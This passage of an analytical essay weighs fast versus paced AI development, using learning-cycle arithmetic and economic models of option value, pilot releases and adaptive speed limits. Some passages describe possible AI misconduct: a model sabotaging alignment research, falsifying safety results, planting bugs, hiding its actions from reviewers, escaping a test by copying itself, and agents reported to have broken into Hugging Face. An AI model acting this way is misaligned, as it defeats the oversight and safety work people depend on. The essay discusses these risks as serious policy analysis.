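Growth during one learning cycle depends only on the ratio of the cycle's length to the doubling time. A company with a twelve-month cycle and a four-month doubling time can cut that growth from eight times to 2.8 times by learning twice as fast or by halving its rate of progress. An accelerationist would choose faster learning and a supporter of pacing would choose slower progress, but the results are identical on this measure.

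Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong in new ways, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, but task length doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for eight hours may be safer than one that can work for an hour, if its developer has taught it to stop when it meets a restriction. A very short task, such as explaining how to make a poison, can be among the most harmful.

A lesson can also outlast several doublings. For example, the discovery that agents behave badly when given impossible tasks may hold for years. If each doubling of task length made a fifth of all lessons useless, and task length doubled every four months, about 89% of lessons would still apply after a two-month cycle and about 51% after a twelve-month one. Nobody has measured the real share, which could be very different for small faults and catastrophic ones.

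### Adaptation lag

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, define adaptation lag as safety and governance measures falling behind quickly changing AI abilities. Developers can't test and introduce protections fast enough. Officials may not know that a danger exists, because in 2025 the American and British institutes that test AI examined models only before release and had no way to follow those that companies used internally. Clymer and colleagues thought the lag was arguably already a problem.

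Many people who build AI share the concern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. In 17 of the 25 transcripts, they found descriptions of adaptation lag, in which laws, institutions and human understanding fall behind the technology. Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

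The interviews show what some well-informed people fear, but not how common the fear is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to talk about the subject may have worried about it more than the rest. One person developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Many participants also doubted the scenario. In 16 transcripts, researchers were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical limits, such as a shortage of computing power.

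### Using AI to shorten the cycle

An accelerationist can answer that AI speeds up correction as well as capability. Christiano argued in 2022 that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He added that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than producing one, so people could use ideas from AI that they would not have thought of themselves.

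Anthropic's models have already outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem with an easily measured result. But a model that optimizes heavily for a score may raise it without solving the real problem.

Google DeepMind's plan also depends on AI doing much of this work. Shah and colleagues expect human researchers to become obsolete at some point, after which each generation of AI would help align the next, a process they call bootstrapping. This requires a model that is aligned and tries its best. A company might be able to stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster by watching it closely and restricting its access, but these measures can't make the model do good research. The model could sabotage the work, and novel research is hard to check.

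Clymer and colleagues list some ways it might do so, including falsifying the results of safety experiments and planting bugs that delay progress. They advise developers not to let AI judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Christiano now sounds less confident about checking. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he predicts large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. People would then need AI to review other AI, although models can disguise what they are doing.

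How much AI shortens the learning cycle therefore depends on which parts people are willing to hand over to it. Suppose a company takes ten days to notice a fault, 20 to find and fix the cause, and 30 to check the fix. AI then cuts the second step from 20 days to two, and speeds up progress so that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every two months instead of every four.

| | Learning cycle | Growth in task length during the cycle |
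|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 60 days | 1.4 times |
| AI speeds up progress and fixes | 42 days | 1.6 times |
| AI speeds up progress, fixes and checks | 15 days | 1.2 times |

If people keep checking at their old speed, the company falls further behind even though it corrects each fault sooner. If AI does the checking too, the company gets ahead of where it started, provided the checks are honest. The accelerationist reply works best for a company that already has an AI it can trust.

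### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In its report of 5 November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of ability and on data that the public can't see, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

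The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that no acceleration was visible. He pointed to OpenAI figures showing that AI could automate only short parts of the research process. He also expected diminishing returns, with each advance requiring more computing power and money than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that progress had become faster but found that it had also become more expensive. They thought new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

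Studies of agents doing research on their own give the sceptics some support. Derek Thompson and a co-author describe an international team that found in July 2026 that agents didn't know when they had adequately solved a problem and rarely abandoned unpromising approaches. The team got similar results with newer models in September. But Thompson and his co-author also cite Anthropic's finding that, when a researcher had made a mistake, Claude was about three times as likely to suggest a better next step in 2026 as in 2024. These findings don't contradict each other, because an agent can be poor at running a project and still be a very useful assistant.

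METR and Naam could both be largely right. AI might give research a large boost without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. Shah and colleagues set out a simple model of the difference, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In that case,

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × *A*^(λ − β),

where *A* is the efficiency of AI software, λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down, even with machines doing all the work.

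The evidence on whether λ or β is larger is inconclusive. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate from computer chess that λ is 0.83 times β, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could be above or below 1. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth longer than the one before when λ is 0.83, and about an eighth less time when λ is 1.2. In fields with poorer data, such as computer vision, the typical estimate of the ratio was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes its predicted progress too fast, and the growing supply of chips, which makes it too slow.

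The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the process to keep accelerating. He predicts in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems whose answers a computer could check.

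If he is right about why mathematics went so fast, work on capability may speed up sooner than work on safety, because a program can check whether a model's code runs, but it is much harder to check whether a model would behave honestly when nothing suggests it is being watched.

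## What economic models say about learning by doing and by waiting

People have to choose how fast to release AI before they know whether the lessons from one system will hold for the next. Since the 1970s economists have built models of choices like this, in which someone can act now or wait and learn more. The models show when speed, delay or a small trial is the best choice, though they can't show how dangerous AI is. The best choice depends largely on how people learn about a danger. In learning by doing, information comes only from building or using the technology at some scale. In learning by waiting, it comes with time and study while the scale of use stays the same.

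### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government owns a wild valley that it could flood for a reservoir. If it floods the valley and later discovers that a rare plant grew only there, it is too late to save the plant. By waiting, it can still build the reservoir after discovering that nothing rare grows there.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should develop less land now than someone who ignores that possibility. This holds even for people who care only about the average outcome. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

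Economists call this extra reason to wait quasi-option value, or often just option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain about the outcome, cannot undo the decision, and could learn more by waiting. A government that will know no more about the valley next year therefore gains no option value by waiting until then.

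People can survey a valley without flooding it, whereas accelerationists think people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it. If they are right, waiting keeps open the choice of whether to use AI but does little to help people make that choice well.

### A technology that may be good or bad

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case full use brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being bad, in which case full use does harm worth 100 in each period. The average result of using it for one period is

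0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

People who could use the technology only once would be better off not using it. If they have two periods, they may be able to use what they learn in the first period in the second.

Suppose they release it to everyone at once and know by the end of the first period whether it is good. If they can stop it, they will continue only with a good technology, and the release is worth

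−1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

If they cannot stop it, they face the same average loss again, so it is worth −1 − 1 = −2. They learn the same amount in both cases, but the knowledge is valuable only if they can act on it.

Now suppose they wait for one period. If they learn from study whether the technology is good, they release it only if it is, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they learn nothing, releasing it late is worth −1, so they do better by never releasing it, which is worth 0.

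They could also run a pilot at a tenth of the full scale. If benefits and harms both shrink to a tenth, the pilot loses 0.1 on average. If it still reveals the truth, and people can stop it, it is worth −0.1 + 9 = 8.9. If they can't stop it, there is a 10% chance that the pilot is bad and continues to do harm worth 10 in the second period, which lowers its value by 1 to 7.9.

| Choice in the first period | Worth, if people can stop a release | Worth, if they cannot |
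|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 8 | −2 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, if waiting teaches nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot that reveals the truth | 8.9 | 7.9 |

An accelerationist who believes that people can stop a release and that waiting teaches them nothing should compare 8 with 0, which strongly favors speed. A critic who believes that nobody can stop a release and that study will reveal whether the technology is bad should compare −2 with 9, which favors waiting. The two agree on how likely the technology is to be bad and how much harm it would do.

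Because of option value, waiting can be better than a release that looks worthwhile. If a bad technology did harm worth only 50, each period of full use would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A release that could not be stopped would be worth 8, but waiting to learn whether the technology was bad would still be worth 9. Releasing at once would be better only if the harm were below 45.

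### When a small trial fails

The pilot scores well in both columns only because, in this example, it always reveals the truth and does a tenth of the harm, so its score doesn't settle the argument in favor of a middle course. Still, Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose any scale between nothing and everything.

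Suppose instead that the pilot exposes a bad technology only half the time, and that people release every technology it doesn't expose. They will then release a bad technology in the second period in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The pilot is worth 9 − 5 − 0.1 = 3.9 if they can stop it.

| Chance that the pilot exposes a bad technology | Worth, if people can stop it | Worth, if they cannot |
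|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In the last row, running the pilot is worse than abandoning the technology. How much a pilot reveals depends partly on how often a bad technology fails visibly. If full use would cause a single visible failure, a pilot on a random tenth of users has a 10% chance of including it. If full use would cause six, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Some harms appear only at a large scale. For example, a trial in one school can show whether pupils like an AI tutor, but it can't show what would happen to a country where nobody had learned to write without one.

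A pilot also fails if its harm doesn't shrink with its scale. Suppose that a good pilot brings benefits worth 1 but a bad one does the full harm of 100. The first period is then worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1.

With 9 added for the second period, the pilot is worth −0.1 if people can stop the harm. If they can't, they lose another 10 on average, and the pilot is worth −10.1. An infectious virus is as dangerous when it escapes from a small laboratory as from a large one. The same could be true of an AI agent that copies itself out of a small test.

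### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a whole economy that learns by waiting. Each of its many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The economists give schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from classrooms even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

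A sector should switch once

gain from using the new technology now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck.

A year without disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so the right-hand side tends to fall. The sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow slowly, then faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and an even chance that a sector gets stuck. The harm in each affected sector is one to five times what the sector would have produced with the old technology if the old and new technologies were equally good. On these figures, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the new one should take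 about 40 years to reach every sector when it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

It seems odd that people should adopt a technology more slowly because it is improving faster. The reason is that the harm grows with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent harm that starts at 1 a year counts today as

1 ÷ (0.04 − growth rate).

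That is about 71 if the harm grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

This result challenges the view that rapid progress calls for rapid adoption, but it depends on the harm being large. Where the harm is smaller than what the new technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement should lead to faster adoption. The figure of 500 also depends on the growth rate being very close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the two figures would be about 42 and 83.

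Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that people learn equally fast whether one sector or every sector has switched, which greatly favours waiting. They make this assumption mainly for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about the dangers, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

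Companies in the model adopt AI too quickly because they suffer only part of the harm. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the sector that ought to wait longest might adopt first. A tax on every use of AI would slow all the sectors without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the most dangerous sectors from adopting AI until the risk has fallen.

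### If knowledge comes only with use

The economist Joshua Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and asks what changes if people learn by doing instead. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model much like the example above. If a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who adopt it. Releasing it to a tenth of them therefore gives a 10% chance of exposing the harm, and in the earlier example a pilot with that chance was worse than doing nothing.

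Gans finds that if people can stop a release, they should release the technology to everyone or to nobody. In the example, full release is worth 8 even though the first period loses 1 on average, because the information gained is worth much more than the loss. Full release is worthwhile if the chance of a bad technology is below one in six, whereas for a single period the chance would have to be below one in 11. In this exact form of the accelerationist argument, someone who expects a technology to do more harm than good should still release it to find out.

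The result is more moderate if nobody can reverse adoption. Suppose people release the technology to a share *x* of users, and then to everyone if they see no harm. With the numbers in the example,

value = −*x* + (10*x* − 1) − 10*x*².

The first term is the average loss in the first period, the second is the value of going on to full release after no bad news, and the last is the loss from harm that people have detected but cannot stop. The best share is 45%, which gives a value of about 1, compared with −2 for full release and 0 for never releasing.

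Gans compares people who can learn with people who can't, and separates optimists, who expect the technology to do more good than harm, from pessimists, who don't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

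So the possibility of learning can make optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. Gans doesn't claim that real-world use always teaches more. Laboratory tests work well when conditions in the lab resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour. For example, a chatbot might discourage students at first by making it easy to cheat in exams, then help them over several years as a personal tutor.

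He mostly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Like Matthew Barnett's examples, his model gives more support to wider use of existing AI than to training stronger systems.

Gans also finds that preparation can reduce the need for speed when people can reverse adoption. Better protection against misinformation or cyberattacks makes any mistake less harmful, so people gain less by rushing to discover it. He wants governments to support several approaches to building AI, because if they discover a serious fault in the dominant one, they will struggle to abandon it without a working alternative. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors more than safety did.

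Learning by doing in one country can also benefit others. Each country may therefore experiment too little, since it bears all the risk but gets only part of the benefit. The shared benefit also gives a cautious country a reason to let others experiment first.

### Tests when the company is too hopeful

So far, everyone has agreed about how likely the technology is to be bad. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. Their developer is more optimistic than the public and suffers little or none of the harm that its product does to others. It can release the product to everyone or first run a beta test, in which a limited group of people use it. The chance that the test produces useful information is

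(number of testers ÷ number needed for certainty)^α,

where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of the necessary people has a 10% chance of success, and one with a quarter of them has a 50% chance. The smaller α is, the more a small test reveals. If α were 1, the chance would rise in step with the number of people, as Gans assumes.

A natural remedy is to make the developer pay for all the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works only if the developer and the public agree about the risk. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance that the technology is bad at 1% instead of 10%. The developer then expects a period of full use to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, even after paying for the harm, so it will release the technology at once. A tax based on expected harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator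 knew what the developer believed, and the developer has a reason to overstate its worry.

In their solution, the regulator first either allows full release or requires a beta test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. They note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted limited trials of new products since Britain began them in 2015. When they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did something very similar by restricting its Claude Mythos model to selected users.

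The policy is best given the regulator's estimate of the risk, but that estimate may be wrong. In the example, a regulator who believes the chance of a bad technology is 10% will require a pilot. If the chance is really 1%, and people could have stopped a full release, requiring the pilot causes a loss of about 8, mostly in missed benefits. Releasing to everyone when the chance is really 10% causes a loss of only 0.9. If nobody can stop a release, the loss is about 7 from an unnecessary pilot and about 10 from a mistaken full release. Which mistake is worse therefore depends heavily on whether people can reverse the decision, and Guerreiro and colleagues mostly assume that they can.

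### A speed limit that moves

People probably learn about AI both by using it and by studying it over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The company understands the technology better as the scale grows and as time passes. It may know more than a regulator does, and it either cares less about harm than the public does or gains more from success.

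The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the public the best result in the worst case. They prove that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and changes as new information arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company offer an AI tutor to 5% of schools in the first year. It could raise the cap to 20% in the second if pupils did well, or keep it at 5% if the results were unclear.

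The regulator caps the pace of scale-up at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, it follows that path, and the regulator could not have done better. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company cares less about harm than the public does, any information that makes it hold back would also make the public want it to, so its private knowledge can only improve the outcome.

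Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to replace a rule may wait for that to happen. This second proof assumes that the technology has a limited number of possible levels.

A cautious cap that guards against the worst case may not give the best average result. If the danger turns out to be small, the cap may have sacrificed years of benefits. The model also assumes that a company cannot profit from a technology that harms the public. That assumption fails for a platform that makes money from disinformation, which would not choose to stay below the cap, whatever it knew.

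Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports pacing in general, but they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause in training large AI models looked premature, because stronger systems had taught people a great deal without doing significant harm. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive limit is meant to adjust to events like this.

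### Growth against survival

These models weigh harm against benefits in the same units, so a large enough gain can make up for any disaster. This is reasonable for lost jobs but much less so for extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI makes the economy grow faster but has a small chance of killing everyone. In that model, whether people should use AI depends on how much they dislike risk and on whether the benefits of getting richer eventually level off.

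Suppose, with invented numbers, that being alive at today's income is worth 6 to someone and being dead is worth 0. In one case, every tenfold rise in income adds 2.3. In the other, each tenfold rise adds less than the one before, and the gains never total more than 1.

| Income multiplied by | Largest acceptable risk of death, if benefits keep growing | If benefits level off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
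| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 14% |

If the benefits of greater wealth level off, an accelerationist who expects AI to make everyone a thousand times richer can justify hardly any more risk than one who expects it to make them ten times richer. The prospect of longer life would be a stronger argument, because it adds to what a person loses by dying too soon.

Researchers have also studied how growth affects existential risk over time. In an early model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the risk rises as people consume more, then falls once they put enough research into reducing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a later paper by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, like Jones's, assumes people already know the risk and finds that limited use of a dangerous technology can still be best.

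Faster growth could help in a world like this by bringing the safer period forward. Suppose the dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk of extinction each year and would last 40 years, for a total risk of about 18%. Passing through it in 20 years would cut the total to about 10%. But if moving twice as fast also doubled the yearly risk, the total would still be about 18%. The benefit depends on the danger coming from the time spent in the dangerous stage rather than from the new technologies people invent during it. These models don't help decide which is true, because they leave out learning about the risk.

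### The patient who cannot wait

Nick Bostrom, who gave the objection about unrecoverable errors its standard form, later argued for moving fairly quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people already alive and finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

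Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Superintelligence then raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing them at once is below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom's simplest model reaches the same percentage. It shows only when life expectancy would rise, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it treats a person's thousandth year as being as valuable as their next one. His more complicated models change these assumptions. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes him favour an earlier date, perhaps because the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

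The case for delay depends on how quickly safety improves. If a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay improves that person's chances of survival only if it cuts the 20% by at least 0.8 percentage points. An early delay may not achieve that if researchers have little to study, but a delay just before full deployment may, because they could study the finished system. Bostrom likewise advises, in many of the cases he considers, developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

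This is acceleration followed by learning by waiting, and it works only if people can safely keep the finished system out of use. An agent that escaped during testing would end the pause before people chose to end it.

The conclusion also depends on leaving out people not yet born. Extinction, unlike a short delay, would prevent all future generations from living. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to consider what timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside because the paper was already long. Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, discusses the paper in *Full speed ahead* and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

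### Numbers that nobody has measured

The four models of learning and regulation reach different conclusions largely because their assumptions differ. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the few numbers that determine the best path in their model.

| Unknown | What the models assume |
|---|---|
| How much people learn without using AI more widely | Acemoglu and Lensman: everything they need, in time. Gans: nothing, when learning is by doing |
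| How much a small trial reveals | Gans: in proportion to its size. Guerreiro and colleagues: more than in proportion |
| Whether people can reverse adoption | Acemoglu and Lensman: an even chance. Koh and Sanguanmoo: never. Guerreiro and colleagues: yes, in the main case |
| The chance of a disaster | Acemoglu and Lensman: 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts |
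| How harm changes with scale | All four: a small enough release does little harm |

All four models rest on the assumption that a smaller release does less harm. That is reasonable for an AI tutor that teaches badly, but it excludes the case that worries Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single system in a single laboratory could kill everyone. A theorem that favours gradual release on this assumption doesn't apply to a danger that is just as large at the smallest scale.

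The best choice also depends heavily on the chance of disaster. In the two-period example, waiting to learn the truth is better than an unstoppable release if the technology has a 5% chance of being bad, but releasing it at once is better if the chance is 4%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI model accurately enough to distinguish 4% from 5%.

Companies could measure some of the other numbers. For each serious fault, they could record how long it took to find, how many people had used the model by then, and whether a test or a user found it. After a few dozen faults, they would have a rough idea of how much they learn from wider use. They could also practise withdrawing a model from a few large customers to find out how long it takes and what stops working.
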